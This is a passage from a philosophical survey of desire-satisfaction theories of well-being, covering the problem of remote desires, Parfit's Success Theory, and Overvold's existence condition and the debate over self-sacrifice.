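In defence, Yu points to a frustrated desire that the story leaves out. Readers of a thought experiment assume that its characters have ordinary psychologies, including desires that nobody has mentioned. Yu first applies this to Faith, an air force pilot in an example by Dale Dorsey. She can become an astronaut, as she has long wanted, or take a pill that makes her want just as strongly to remain a pilot. If each desire has strength 5, the options look equally good for her. But she probably also wants to keep the ambitions that make her who she is. If that desire has strength 3, becoming an astronaut gives 5 + 3 = 8, while taking the pill frustrates the desire and gives 5 − 3 = 2.

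In Parfit's case, the hidden desire is the desire to know whether the stranger has recovered, which Forrester also considered. Suppose the desire for the recovery has a strength of 5 and the desire to know has a strength of 3. When the stranger recovers without Parfit hearing of it, Parfit gains 5 − 3 = 2. If he had found out, as people usually do when they get what they want, he would have gained 5 + 3 = 8. Yu thinks people mistake the unusually small gain of 2 for no gain.

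This explanation handles the case of many strangers better than Lukas's does. If Parfit has a hundred such desires and all are satisfied, he gets 500 on Lukas's theory. If the hidden desires are counted too, he gets 200, whereas he would have got 800 if he had received the news each time. This explanation also covers the usual examples fairly well, since nobody can find out how many atoms there are or what Napoleon's favourite colour was.

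An obvious objection is that the loss comes too early to hide the gain. Parfit doesn't know the stranger's fate on the day they meet, so his desire to know seems frustrated from the start, long before the recovery. Yu replies that the desire is probably conditional on there being a fact to know, and that until there is one, the desire is neither satisfied nor frustrated. Even if this is wrong, Yu adds, Parfit gains only 5 when the stranger recovers, while a person who heard the news would gain 8.

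The second reply is weak, since a gain of 5 isn't easy to mistake for zero. Cases in which the person finds out raise a more serious difficulty. If the recovery seems to do Parfit no good because his desire to know is frustrated, a letter with the news should make the benefit obvious. Barrett imagined a well-wisher who never stops caring and hears the news at once, and still found no benefit beyond the pleasure of hearing it. Yu and Heathwood find it more plausible that an informed Parfit benefits, but the frustrated desire to know cannot explain the judgement of those who don't.

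Yu also compares two versions of a case in which Parfit neither wants to know nor wants not to know whether the stranger recovers. In the first, Parfit wants the stranger to recover, and in the second he does not have that desire. The stranger recovers in both. Yu finds it plausible that Parfit's life goes slightly better in the first. This is the same kind of comparison as Kate before and after the pill, but the desire is more admirable, which may influence the verdict. It is good to care about sick strangers, and a life with more kindness in it can seem better without being better for the person who lives it.

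### When the remote desire dominates a life

Both defences depend on the benefit being small, or at least much smaller than usual. As Yu acknowledges, neither helps much if a remote desire is stronger than everything else the person wants. Someone might care far more about whether people flourish centuries from now than about knowing whether they will, and would show it by spending much more time and money on helping them flourish than on finding out. The hidden desire to know would then cancel only a fraction of the gain, so Yu does not claim to have solved the problem.

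Suppose a woman's desire that people in the 29th century flourish has a strength of 500, and her desire to know whether they will has a strength of 50. She can do nothing to help them and will never find out what happens to them. Her other desires, for health, friends and satisfying work, have a combined strength of 100 and are all frustrated. On the unrestricted theory, each satisfied desire adds its strength to her total and each frustrated desire subtracts it. If people in the 29th century flourish, her total is 500 − 50 − 100 = 350. If they don't, it is −500 − 50 − 100 = −650. Her neighbour, who has the same ordinary desires, all satisfied, and no strong wishes about the future, scores 100. The theory implies that the sick, lonely woman may have had a much better life than her neighbour, and that whether she did depends on events eight centuries after her death.

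Lukas could answer that the example is unfair to her. On his view, a person's desires determine what makes their life worth living, and she cares about the future more than anything else. If we say that she did badly, we are judging her by her neighbour's priorities. This reply has some force. If she could learn that people would flourish, she might well say that it was worth all her misery. But this would be a strange thing to say if their flourishing had made her life go splendidly. It makes more sense if she thinks her own life went badly but something more important went well.

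Some very strong desires about other things seem to affect well-being. Heathwood gives the example of devoted sports fans, who may want their team to win as intensely as they want anything for themselves. It is plausible that they benefit when it does, but fans usually watch the match and celebrate afterwards. Judy never learned what happened to her institution, but she had spent thirty years building it. The woman who cares about the 29th century will never learn whether her desire is satisfied and has not worked towards it, and making the desire stronger doesn't make it any easier to believe that its satisfaction benefits her. Lukas can still accept that she benefits, as he does with the stranger, but he can no longer explain the contrary intuition by saying that the benefit is too small to notice.

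## Parfit's Success Theory: only desires about one's own life

After rejecting the unrestricted theory, Parfit considers the Success Theory, which counts only a person's desires about their own life. A wish for a stranger's recovery is about the stranger's life, so its relevance factor *r* is 0. A wish to be a good parent is about one's own life, so its factor is 1. The theory gives the result most people want in the stranger's case, but it is hard to say which desires are about one's own life.

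### The Success Theory and Preference-Hedonism

Parfit explains the Success Theory by comparing it with Preference-Hedonism, the theory that counts only desires about one's own experiences. He doubts that any single feeling is common to quenching a thirst, solving an intellectual problem and knowing that one's child is happy. He thinks these experiences are alike in that people want them while having them. Preference-Hedonism builds on this view of pleasure, so it allows that an experience can be better for someone without being pleasant in the ordinary sense. Parfit borrows an example from Griffin about Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric. Preference-Hedonism implies that thinking in torment was better for Freud, since he preferred it.

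Preference-Hedonism also excludes the stranger's recovery, as Heathwood points out, because a recovery Parfit never hears about doesn't affect his experiences. But it excludes much more than the Success Theory does. Parfit imagines strongly wanting other people not to deceive him. A deception he never suspects doesn't affect his experiences, as with the deceived businessman. If the desire has a strength of 7, the deception counts as −7 on the Success Theory, because the desire is about his own life, and as 0 on Preference-Hedonism.

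### What the restriction excludes

Parfit admits that it may be unclear what the words "about our own lives" exclude. Suppose someone wants their life to be such that all their desires are satisfied, whatever those desires are about. This looks like a desire about their own life. But if the stranger dies, this desire is not satisfied, so the stranger's fate seems to affect how well off the person is. For this person, the Success Theory seems to coincide with the unrestricted theory.

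Parfit replies that a Success Theorist should deny that this desire is really about the person's own life. He draws on the distinction between a real change and a Cambridge change. If Parfit cuts his cheek while shaving, that is a real change in him. The cut also changes what is true of Confucius, because his planet has now had one more shaving accident since his death. That is merely a Cambridge change, since nothing has happened to Confucius. Similarly, if the stranger dies, it becomes false that all the person's desires are satisfied, but nothing has happened in the person's own life.

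Parfit then describes two exiles, neither of whom can ever learn what happens to his children. The first wants his children's lives to go well. He might claim that he wants to live the life of someone whose children's lives go well, but Parfit thinks this is not really a desire about his own life either. If an avalanche kills one of the children and the exile never hears of it, his own life does not go worse.

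The other exile has tried to give his children the right education, good habits and psychological strength, and one of his strongest desires is to be a successful parent. But the education he chose makes one child unemployable, another has a mental breakdown, and another becomes a petty thief. His mistakes are partly to blame for these failures. Parfit thinks this man has a worse life, although he doesn't know it, because his life has failed in one of the ways in which he most wanted it to succeed.

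The three theories give these verdicts:

| What happens, unknown to the person | Unrestricted theory | Success Theory | Preference-Hedonism |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger recovers | Better | No difference | No difference |
| People deceive someone who wants them not to | Worse | Worse | No difference |
| An avalanche kills the exile's child | Worse | No difference | No difference |
| The exile's mistakes as a parent ruin his children's lives | Worse | Worse | No difference |

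### What separates the two exiles

The two stories differ in what the exile wants, whether he helped cause what happened, and how much he had put into it. Parfit changes all three at once, so it helps to change them one at a time.

On the Success Theory, helping to cause a child's misfortune is not enough to make a parent worse off. Suppose that before leaving, the first exile sensibly sent his child to live with careful relatives in the mountains, and the avalanche kills the child there. He has helped to cause the death, but he made no mistake as a parent. If the death did not make his life worse in Parfit's version, it is hard to see why it should do so here. Suppose instead that a father's mistakes ruined his children's lives, but he never cared what kind of parent he was and wanted only that they should do well. He played the same causal role as Parfit's failed parent, but he had no desire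 about his own life that their failure could frustrate, so the Success Theory implies that he is no worse off.

Effort is not enough either. A mother might spend twenty years on her children's education entirely for their sakes, in a project as large as the failed parent's that fails just as badly. If she wants only for her children to flourish, the Success Theory implies that she loses nothing. This is odd, because the parent who worried about his own record then has more to lose than the parent who thought only of the children. A Success Theorist could reply that hardly anyone works at something for twenty years without also wanting the work to succeed, which is probably true of real parents. But the mother's loss then depends on a second desire that she may never have noticed, and her much stronger desire for her children's happiness still has no bearing on her well-being.

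On the Success Theory, whether a desire counts depends on its content. Being a successful parent is different from having successful children. A bad parent's children may thrive because of a good school, and a parent who did everything right may lose a child in an avalanche. The failed parent's causal role matters because it is part of what he wanted. He wanted the way he raised his children to turn out well for them. If a war had ruined their lives instead, that would not have shown that he failed as a parent.

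The children's later lives are part of the exile's failure, not just evidence of a failure that was already complete when he went into exile. If the same bad education had done no damage, he would have made the same mistakes, but it would be much less clear that he had failed in the way he cared about. So distant events that he knows nothing about can help determine whether a desire about his own life is satisfied. The Success Theory depends on this result, but the result also makes the Cambridge comparison harder to apply.

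### Repackaged desires

If the content of a desire determines whether it counts, a small change in content might turn a remote desire into a relevant one. Lukas supposes that Parfit, instead of desiring that the stranger be cured, desires to live a life in a world where the stranger is cured. This is worded as a desire about his own life, and if the Success Theory counts it, the cure benefits him. Lukas thinks anyone who found the original desire irrelevant must find this one irrelevant too.

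The same trick works for any desire. *Sumner On Desires and Well-Being* (Bykvist 2002) describes the general form as a desire to have some feature *F*, where *F* may be a mere Cambridge property. Bykvist was criticising Mark Overvold's related restriction, under which a desire counts only if its object requires the person to exist. *Scales for Scope* (von Kriegstein 2018) gives the example of a desire to live in a universe with an even number of stars.

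While a speaker is alive, "I live in a world where *p*" is true exactly when *p* is true. Suppose that one person wants the stranger to be cured and another wants to live in a world where the stranger is cured, each with a strength of 6. If only the second desire counts, the cure is worth 0 to the first person and 6 to the second. It is implausible that a person could gain so much by wanting the same thing in a more roundabout way.

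The whole-life version of the theory, which Parfit prefers, has the same problem, because the life a person most wants to lead could be one in a world where the stranger is cured.

Lukas expects some readers to object that the repackaging is a verbal trick. He answers that defenders of the theory must explain what "about a person's life" means, and that he knows of no plausible explanation. Parfit's distinction between real and Cambridge changes is the obvious candidate, since he introduced it to deal with desires of this kind.

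### How much the Cambridge test excludes

On a strict reading, a person really changes only if their body or mind changes. This excludes the repackaged desires, but also most of the desires that distinguish the Success Theory from Preference-Hedonism, such as those of the deceived businessman and the victim of Feinberg's undiscovered libel. It also excludes the failed parent's desire. He is far away when his children's lives fall apart, and Parfit even allows that this could happen after the man's death, when he can no longer really change. A Success Theorist who adopted the strict reading would have to give up the verdicts that made the theory attractive.

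The test might work better if it applied to the person's life instead of the person. Kagan (1992), in *The Limits of Well-Being*, concedes in a note that a life, unlike a person, may consist of more than facts about a body and a mind. A marriage or a reputation seems to be part of someone's life, and other people can damage it out of that person's sight. The libel could then be a real change in the victim's life even though it is not a real change in the victim. This fits Parfit's wording, since he restricts the theory to desires about people's *lives*. But the revised test leaves open which facts belong to a life, which is very close to the original question. On Lukas's broad account, a life includes the fact that a desire about the stranger came true, so the stranger's recovery would count again.

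Another possible test is whether one person could have the desired feature while another person in the same world lacks it. If the stranger is cured, everyone alive lives in a world where the stranger is cured, and the same holds if the number of stars is even. But one woman can have a good reputation while her neighbour has a bad one. Counting only features that can differ between people would exclude the examples from Lukas and von Kriegstein and keep the desires for a good reputation, honest friends and success as a parent.

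However, a slightly different rewording of the desire gets around this test. Parfit might want to be someone who once met a stranger who later recovered. This is not true of most people, so the desire passes. The first exile's desire to live the life of someone whose children do well also passes, because some people's children do badly, even though Parfit explicitly says that this desire should not count.

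In both examples, the part of the desire that concerns the person is already settled. Parfit has met the stranger, and the exile has his children. Only what happens to someone else is still open. With the failed parent, however, even if it is settled how he raised his children and that their lives went badly, it is still open whether the one led to the other, and his success as a parent depends on the answer. Deception and reputation also differ from the two examples, because they depend on what other people do and think towards the person who has the desire.

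A Success Theorist could therefore say that a person's desire is about their own life if its object is a state of their body or mind, something they do or bring about, or how other people treat or regard them. This definition gives Parfit's verdict in every case so far. It excludes the desires about the stranger, the stars and the avalanche, however anyone words them, and includes those about reputation, honesty and success as a parent.

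The obvious worry is that someone could draw up such a list just by asking which desires seem relevant to well-being. Heathwood (2005), in *Desire-Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, raises a similar worry about the idea that some desires "directly concern" the person who has them. He imagines wanting his papers to be widely read and highly regarded, making this his life's work, and living to enjoy his success. Intuitively, he thinks, this desire directly concerns him, but people who say so may just mean that satisfying it is relevant to his welfare. If so, the restriction tells us only that the desires relevant to well-being are relevant to well-being, and Heathwood concludes that it is a dead end.

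The list above is not circular in that way, because anyone can apply it without a view about well-being. They can investigate whether a certain education made a child unemployable, or whether a woman's neighbours think well of her. The list also doesn't turn the Success Theory into an objective list theory. As Parfit explains, an objective list theorist holds that people want not to be deceived because deception is bad for them, while a Success Theorist holds that deception is bad for them because they want not to be deceived. On the Success Theory, a libel does no harm in itself to someone who doesn't care about their reputation.

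The charge that the list is arbitrary is harder to answer. The list excludes a devoted fan's desire for their team to win, which Heathwood thinks a desire theory should count. It also treats the good opinion of others, however distant, as part of a person's life, but not their recovery from an illness, with no reason given for the difference. The list may well match what people ordinarily mean by a desire about one's own life, but that would solve the scope problem only if there were some reason to think that well-being depends on the ordinary meaning of those words.

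### The Oppressed Author

Forrester thinks the Success Theory gives the wrong explanation of the stranger case. In his counterexample, Oppressed Author, a confidant smuggles an author's manuscript abroad, where it succeeds without the author's knowledge. Forrester admits that intuition alone cannot settle whether the author benefits. But he argues that people who think Parfit gains nothing from the stranger's recovery should think the same about the author, even though the author's desire is about his own life, because ignorance explains the lack of benefit in both cases.

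A Success Theorist should probably accept that the author's desire counts as being about his own life, and conclude that he is better off even though he doesn't know it. Strictly speaking, the desire's object is what happens to a manuscript, but that manuscript is the product of years of his work. Von Kriegstein also expects most people to agree that an author's desire for readers to appreciate her books is relevant to her well-being, at least if they do so in her lifetime.

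Comparing the author with Parfit's failed parent makes this conclusion easier to accept. Both men work for years at something, but the result comes about far away and they never learn of it. If an undiscovered failure makes the parent's life worse, an undiscovered success should make the author's life better. A second comparison also helps. If another author's confidant panicked at the border and burned the only copy of his manuscript, and neither author ever heard what happened, it would be natural to think that the first author's life went better and that only the second author's work was wasted. On Forrester's view, however, the first author's ignorance cancels any benefit from publication. It is much less natural to think that, of two people who each wished a stranger well, the one whose stranger recovered had the better life.

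Someone who shares Forrester's intuition may be unpersuaded by this comparison and also reject Parfit's verdict on the failed parent. They would then have to deny that other things people never discover harm them. Heathwood gives the example of a person whose spouse has an affair, which the person is strongly averse to but never finds out about. The affair never affects anything else they care about. If it harms them anyway, Heathwood says, requiring awareness cannot solve the problem of remote desires.

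Forrester states his awareness condition as a condition on benefits, so he could respond that unnoticed frustrations harm people even though unnoticed satisfactions do not benefit them. The affair would then be bad for the spouse, and the children's failure would be bad for the exile. But the stranger's death would also be bad for Parfit. If Parfit's desire has a strength of 6, an unreported recovery would count as 0 and an unreported death as −6, so how well his life went would still depend on what happened to a stranger he never saw again. To avoid this, Forrester would have to either apply the condition to harms as well, and so deny that the affair harms the spouse, or exclude desires about strangers in some other way, such as by counting only desires about one's own life.

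A defender of the restriction must also answer Forrester's complaint about vagueness by explaining what happens when someone satisfies a borderline desire. Suppose a teacher wants a former pupil to succeed through what she taught him. He does succeed, but she taught him for only one term, and her lessons were a small contribution among many. It is unclear how far his career is something she brought about. A Success Theorist could multiply the strength of her desire by a relevance factor between 0 and 1, so that a desire of strength 5 with a factor of 0.2 would add 1 to her total. The exact factor would be arbitrary, but a vague boundary can still have clear cases on either side. The awareness condition also has borderline cases, such as a person who only half remembers an old piece of good news.

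## Overvold's condition and the problem of self-sacrifice

Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, proposed a sharper test than Parfit's words "about our own lives". On his view, a desire bears on a person's well-being only if its object could not obtain at a time when the person did not exist. This requirement, the existence condition, can be applied without deciding what belongs to a life. Overvold devised it to explain how people can knowingly give up their own good for the sake of others, which many desire theories seemed to make impossible, rather than to deal with strangers on trains.

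### Why sacrifice seemed impossible

Overvold was criticising the view that the act most in a person's self-interest is the one they would most want to perform, all things considered, if they had full information. Richard Brandt had once defended a view of this kind. As Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, explains, Overvold thinks an act of self-sacrifice must be voluntary, the agent must expect to lose well-being by it, and the agent must correctly believe that some available alternative would be better for them. In a note, Overvold adds that people usually keep the word for large losses, but his argument works for a loss of any size:

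1. Suppose that someone performs a genuine act of self-sacrifice.
2. The act is voluntary, so it is what the person most wants to do.
3. The person knows what the act will cost and what the alternatives offer, so this preference is an informed one.
4. According to the theory, the act that a person most wants to perform when informed is the act most in their self-interest.
5. So no alternative would have been better for the person.
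6. But the act is a sacrifice only if some alternative would have been better for them.

Steps 5 and 6 contradict each other, so on this theory nobody ever sacrifices anything. Step 2 may look doubtful, because people sometimes act from duty when they would rather do something else. Overvold replies that he uses "want" to cover any motive. In this sense, someone who acts from duty wants to do their duty.

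His example is a father who wants more than anything else to send his four sons to an expensive college. He has little money but a large life insurance policy, so he takes his own life and makes it look like an accident. The sons go to college and lead happy lives. The theory implies that the father did what was best for himself.

The theory also has the odd consequence that whether a sacrifice is bad for the person who makes it can depend on whether it succeeds. Suppose a woman gives a kidney to a stranger, knowing how much the operation will harm her. If the transplant saves the stranger, and she would still have chosen to give the kidney with full information, the theory implies that giving it was best for her. If the stranger's body was bound to reject the kidney, full information would have changed her mind, so the theory implies that giving it was against her interest.

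Many philosophers accepted Overvold's argument. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, names ten who press it or something close to it, including Brandt, who agreed that he must have some desires that it is not in his interest to satisfy. Hooker (1986), in *Why Should I Be Moral?*, imagines that his strongest informed desire is to relieve another person's pain, and that doing so will leave him in intense pain every day for the rest of his life. He finds it implausible that relieving the other person's pain would be best for him, and concludes that any desire theory that does not allow for such sacrifices needs revision.

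### The existence condition

Returning to hedonism would avoid the problem, because a sacrifice would then be a voluntary act that the agent correctly believes will bring them less pleasure than they could have had. Overvold rejects this because knowledge, power and achievement also seem good in themselves, and we naturally think that people who attain them are better off.

He prefers to keep the desire theory but ignore some of the person's desires. On his account, an act is in someone's self-interest if and only if they would most want to perform it under two conditions. They must be fully aware of the features and outcomes of every act open to them, and only certain rational desires and aversions may motivate their choice. A desire qualifies if its object *O* meets the following condition, in which □ means "it is logically necessary that":

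□(*O* obtains at *t* → the person exists at *t*)

A desire qualifies only if the agent is, in Overvold's words, "an essential constituent" of the desired outcome. The father's sons can attend college after he is dead, and they do, so his desire that they attend doesn't qualify. His desires to see his friends and enjoy his old age do qualify, because he must exist to do these things. Suppose his desire about college has a strength of 10 and his desires about his own future have a combined strength of 7. All things considered, he prefers to die. Based on the qualifying desires alone, he would prefer to live. Living was therefore in his self-interest, and he knowingly gave it up out of love for his sons.

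Under Overvold's condition, other people's fortunes can still affect a person's well-being. If a son's graduation would make his father happy, the father's desire to be happy meets the condition, and Overvold can count the graduation as a means to that happiness. This partly answers Heathwood's complaint about sports fans, since Overvold can count a fan's delight when the team wins, though not the victory itself.

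### An author and her readers

The existence condition leads to the usual verdict on Parfit's stranger. Parfit's desire for the stranger to recover doesn't count, because the stranger can recover at a time when Parfit no longer exists.

For the same reason, as von Kriegstein points out, the condition excludes an author's desire that people appreciate her books, since they could do so after her death. It excludes this desire even if readers admire the books while she is alive, because it excludes any desire that could come true without her.

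The same reasoning excludes some of the desires that made the desire theory attractive. The deceived businessman's desires for love and respect fail the test, because a man's wife can go on loving him and his neighbours can go on respecting him after he dies. Overvold's theory therefore does not count the frustration of these desires as bad for him. Feinberg's undiscovered libel would do its victim no harm in itself either, since the dead can have good or bad reputations.

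Von Kriegstein considers a possible reply on Overvold's behalf, that the author may really have two desires, one that people appreciate her books during her lifetime and another that they do so after her death. The first passes the test. Von Kriegstein finds the division somewhat artificial, and he also objects to how the reply treats the second. Some philosophers think posthumous admiration can benefit an artist, but even they would deny that she benefits from satisfying a desire that an even number of years separate her death from the end of Western civilisation. The existence condition excludes both of these desires on the same grounds, so it can't explain why anyone would treat them differently.

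A worse problem for the reply is that Parfit's desire divides in the same way. He could want the stranger to recover during his own lifetime, and also want the stranger to recover if that happens later. The stranger can't recover during Parfit's lifetime unless Parfit exists at the time, so the first desire meets the existence condition too. If it has a strength of 6 and the stranger recovers the following year, Parfit gains 6. A defender of the reply has to explain why the author's desire divides and Parfit's does not. The author wrote the books, whereas Parfit has no such connection with the recovery, but the existence condition doesn't require such a connection, only that the person be alive at the time.

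### Duty and the reason for a desire

Some desires meet Overvold's condition when they shouldn't. A person's desire to live in a universe with an even number of stars counts, because she can't live in such a universe without existing. All the other repackaged desires that caused problems for the Success Theory count for the same reason.

Barrett mentions a counterexample that matters more for Overvold's purpose, the desire to do one's duty. Suppose an accountant reports her employer's fraud, knowing that it will end her career. Her desire to do her duty has a strength of 9, and her desire to keep her career has a strength of 7. She can't do her duty without existing, so both desires qualify, and Overvold's account implies that reporting the fraud was best for her. It therefore doesn't count her act as self-sacrifice, which is the problem it was meant to solve. Overvold can't easily reply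 that she acted from duty and not from desire, because his own argument assumes that people who act from duty want to do their duty. Even the father's death may not count as self-sacrifice, because if he thinks he owes his sons an education, his desire to do what he owes them may count in favour of his death.

Desires to help other people raise a similar difficulty. Mariqueo-Russell gives the example of someone who wants to help a friend learn to ride a bike and buys the friend one at considerable cost. This desire counts as wholly self-regarding if the only test is whether its content includes the person who has it. Mariqueo-Russell finds it hard to believe that satisfying it benefits the helper as much as satisfying any other self-regarding desire of the same strength.

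A natural repair is to also require that the person's own involvement be the reason for the desire. This adds a requirement about why the person wants something to Overvold's 1980 condition, which concerns only what they want. One test is whether the person would care just as much about the outcome if they had no part in it. Someone who wants to live in a universe with an even number of stars because they like even numbers would be just as pleased by such a universe without them in it. Their own presence isn't the reason for the desire, so the desire no longer counts.

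| What the person wants | Existence condition alone | With the further requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger recovers | Excluded | Excluded |
| The stranger recovers during the person's lifetime | Counts | Excluded, if the concern is only for the stranger |
| The person lives in a universe with an even number of stars | Counts | Excluded, if the person just likes even numbers |
| The person helps a friend learn to ride a bike | Counts | Depends on whether it matters to them who helps |
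| The person does their duty | Counts | Depends on why they care about it |
| Readers appreciate the person's books | Excluded | Excluded |

The further requirement can't help the author. It adds a second hurdle to the existence condition, so it can only exclude more desires.

The repair works for some people who act from duty but not for others. Suppose Ines reports a fraud because investors would otherwise lose their savings, and she would have been just as glad if a colleague had reported it. Her own involvement isn't the reason for her desire, so the desire doesn't count and she has made a sacrifice. Marta reports the same fraud because she once swore to report such things, and it matters to her that she keeps her word, which a colleague's report wouldn't achieve. Her desire still counts, and if it is stronger than her desire to keep her career, she has sacrificed nothing. Yet both women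 lose their careers, and Marta's scruples don't seem to make the loss any smaller. Barrett, who instead allows for sacrifice by asking for whose sake a person wants to do right, is willing to accept that some people benefit from being morally upright.

In the further requirement, the "reason" for a desire has to be what the person now cares about in its object, rather than their motive for acquiring the desire. Hooker imagines a prisoner serving a life sentence who asks the prison psychologists to make him care about his two cellmates, because this would make his own life more pleasant. Years later he can escape, but only by doing something that would greatly harm them, and his concern for them pulls him against escaping. Hooker concludes that the concern is genuinely for them, whatever his motive for acquiring it. Now suppose the prisoner wants to stand by his cellmates. He can't do that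 without existing, so the desire passes the existence condition. If the "reason" for it included his motive for acquiring it, the desire would meet the further requirement as well, and giving up his freedom might be no sacrifice.

Thomas Carson agreed with Overvold that a desire theory needs a restriction to allow for informed self-sacrifice, but he adopted a looser one. According to Mariqueo-Russell, Carson counts self-regarding desires, which are desires for states of affairs that involve the person's own life in some way. His restriction could let the author's desire for readers count again, since the books are her life's work. It also brings back the difficulty of saying which desires are about a person's own life, a difficulty that Overvold's more precise condition avoided.

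In *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice*, Brandt (1991) calls the existence condition counterintuitive and rejects the whole desire theory for two reasons. He argues that people don't think an event worthwhile if they don't like it when it happens, and that the theory has no sensible account of what is good for someone whose desires change.

### A theory that adds up satisfactions

Heathwood's answer to Overvold depends on the fact that desires change. He distinguishes Life Preferentism, which ranks whole lives by the person's preferences between them, from Desire Satisfactionism, which adds up the satisfaction of the desires the person would have within each life. Overvold's argument works only against Life Preferentism, because under Desire Satisfactionism a person can most want a life that contains less satisfaction than another.

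Heathwood applies this to the father. If the father lives on, he sometimes feels guilty about not sending his sons to college, but he gets over it and has a long and satisfying life. Suppose his desire that his sons go to college has a strength of 10, and dying frustrates other desires with a combined strength of 4. If he dies, he scores 10 − 4 = 6 from then on. If he lives, he loses 10 because his sons don't go to college and 5 through guilt, but he gains 60 from desires he satisfies over the years, for a total of −10 − 5 + 60 = 45. He is much better off alive, although he prefers to die. The theory therefore implies that dying is a sacrifice, even though it counts his desire about his sons in full.

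Heathwood explains why a fully informed person might prefer the life with the lower score, even though the other life satisfies his desires better. People can know vividly what they will want later without being moved by it now. Someone may put off going to the dentist, for example, knowing well that they will regret it. This need not be irrational. Heathwood also imagines an evil genius who offers a good Samaritan two lives. In one, she lives in decadence and enjoys it, while everyone else is miserable and she doesn't mind. In the other, she toils and hates it, while everyone else flourishes and she no longer cares whether they do. She knows that the decadent life would satisfy her desires far better, but she can't bring herself to choose it.

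Some reasons to prefer the additive theory have nothing to do with sacrifice. A person's view of their life changes over time, so ranking lives by preference could make the same life good overall at one date and bad overall at another. Heathwood thinks this makes no more sense than saying that the length of a life depends on the date. The additive theory can also explain why eating the cherry pie was a mistake without reference to what the eater would have wanted if fully informed.

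Heathwood notes that Overvold's account still ranks lives by preference. It excludes some desires, but the person still chooses on the basis of what moves them now. Suppose a man dreads the dentist, and would do so even if fully informed. His dread and his desire for healthy teeth both concern his own future, so the existence condition excludes neither. If the dread is stronger and counts as rational, Overvold has to say that staying away is in the man's self-interest. Heathwood can say that it isn't, because of the desires that toothache will frustrate later.

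### Sacrifices with no later cost

The father gives up many years of life, so it is easy to see how his sacrifice lowers the total. Heathwood also considers a sacrifice that leaves the person no worse off later. Alice badly wants to go dancing with her friends on Friday night, but she volunteers at a soup kitchen all evening instead. If people always do what they most want, she wants to be at the soup kitchen more than she wants to go dancing. It seems to follow that she gets more satisfaction there and has sacrificed nothing.

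Heathwood thinks this is a mistake, because the value of an evening at the disco depends on the desires Alice would have had if she had gone. Suppose that at the soup kitchen, her desire to be there has a strength of 6 and her desire to be at the disco has a strength of 4, so her evening scores 6 − 4 = 2. If she had gone to the disco, her desire to be there might have risen to 7, her desire to be at the soup kitchen might have fallen to 2, and she might have gained new desires, with a combined strength of 3, to hear the next song and keep dancing with her partner. That evening would have scored 7 + 3 − 2 = 8, so she did make a sacrifice.

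A critic could stipulate that Alice's desires would have stayed the same. The disco would then have scored 4 − 6 = −2, and the theory would imply that the soup kitchen was better for her. Heathwood accepts this. If Alice would have spent the whole night at the disco wishing she were somewhere else, he sees little reason to insist that she missed a better evening, and her choice is just as admirable either way.

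Mariqueo-Russell thinks this leaves out a familiar kind of sacrifice. Someone who spends a sunny day handing out leaflets about air pollution may feel throughout that they are frustrating a stronger desire to be in the park. Heathwood's explanation assumes that they most want to hand out leaflets. Mariqueo-Russell suggests that a desire can motivate people more, or less, than we would expect from its strength. If the volunteer wants to hand out leaflets with a strength of 3 and to be in the park with a strength of 5, they may still act on the weaker desire. The day then scores 3 − 5 = −2, and the volunteer is worse off for having helped.

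Separating a desire's strength from how much it motivates has independent support. Mariqueo-Russell cites the testimony of a severely depressed man who had always hated the idea of electroshock therapy but had it so that he could attend his son's wedding. When the day came, he still couldn't get out of bed, and he said it broke his heart. It is hard to believe that he didn't really want to go. One could instead say that the volunteer acts on a moral belief, not a desire. Heathwood prefers not to rely on this, because the desire theory would then depend on a disputed account of motivation. Mariqueo-Russell adds that people also make sacrifices against their moral beliefs, for example to save a loved one who they know will go on to do great harm.

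These replies defeat Overvold's claim that a desire theory without restrictions makes sacrifice impossible. But the theory can still be wrong about particular sacrifices. Suppose the kidney donor's desire that the stranger live has a strength of 50, the operation frustrates other desires of hers with a combined strength of 30, and she never learns whether the stranger lived. If she gives the kidney and the stranger lives, she scores 50 − 30 = 20. If she keeps it and the stranger dies, she scores −50. If she gives it and the stranger dies anyway, she scores −50 − 30 = −80. So on the additive theory too, giving the kidney makes her worse off only if the stranger dies anyway.

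Giving the kidney can be better for her even if she doesn't care more about the stranger than about herself. Let *s* be the strength of her desire that the stranger live and *c* the combined strength of the desires that the operation frustrates. If the kidney would save the stranger, giving it is better for her whenever *s* − *c* > −*s*, that is, whenever 2*s* > *c*. If *c* is 30, any *s* above 15 is enough.

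Heathwood could say, as he does about Alice, that the donor acted admirably even if she lost nothing. But Alice spends her evening where she wants to be and knows it. The donor is in pain for months, and all she gets in return is the stranger's recovery, which she never hears about. If her desire about the stranger has a relevance factor of zero, giving the kidney makes her worse off by 30 whether the stranger lives or dies.

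## The view that goals count and mere wishes do not

The kidney donor did more than wish the stranger well. Even if she never hears whether the transplant worked, her life plausibly went better if it did, because otherwise she suffered for nothing. A relevance factor of zero rules this out. Some philosophers therefore distinguish goals from mere wishes and hold that a distant event can affect how well a person's life goes if the person has made it their aim. Many such goals are world-directed, meaning they concern the state of the world or of other people rather than of the person who has them.

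Views of this kind are also called success theories, but they differ from Parfit's Success Theory. *Welfare and the Good Life*, for example, uses the name for the view that people are well off to the extent that they achieve their goals in life, whatever those goals are. Parfit's test was whether a desire is about the person's own life, and a desire can pass either test while failing the other. Suppose a man spends his weekends restoring ponds so that a rare frog will survive, and doesn't care who saves it. The frog's survival is one of his goals, but his desire for it isn't about his own life. His neighbour would like people to think well of her, but she has never done anything about it and never will. Her desire is about her own life, but it isn't a goal.

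### Central ends and rational aims

Griffin suggested the distinction when he discussed his example of the stranger on the train. In a passage that Lukas quotes, Griffin says that he wants both the stranger to succeed and his own children to prosper. His children's prosperity is one of his central aims, and the success of his life will depend on it, but the stranger's success never becomes an aim of his. Both desires are about other people, so a test based only on whom a desire is about would not capture this difference.

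The strength of a desire doesn't explain the difference either. Lukas intensely wants to keep his job, and he also intensely wants the earth to stay in its orbit for the next few days. He is trying to keep his job, but he isn't trying to do anything about the orbit. One suggestion is that a person's central ends are things they intensely want and act to bring about. Its proponent thinks this account is roughly right but denies that it solves the problem of remote desires.

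Scanlon (1996), in *The Status of Well-Being*, considers a desire that a distant star have a certain chemical composition. Normally, a person is no better off if the star has that composition. But Scanlon makes an exception for an astronomer who has devoted a lifetime to a theory that the star's composition would confirm or refute.

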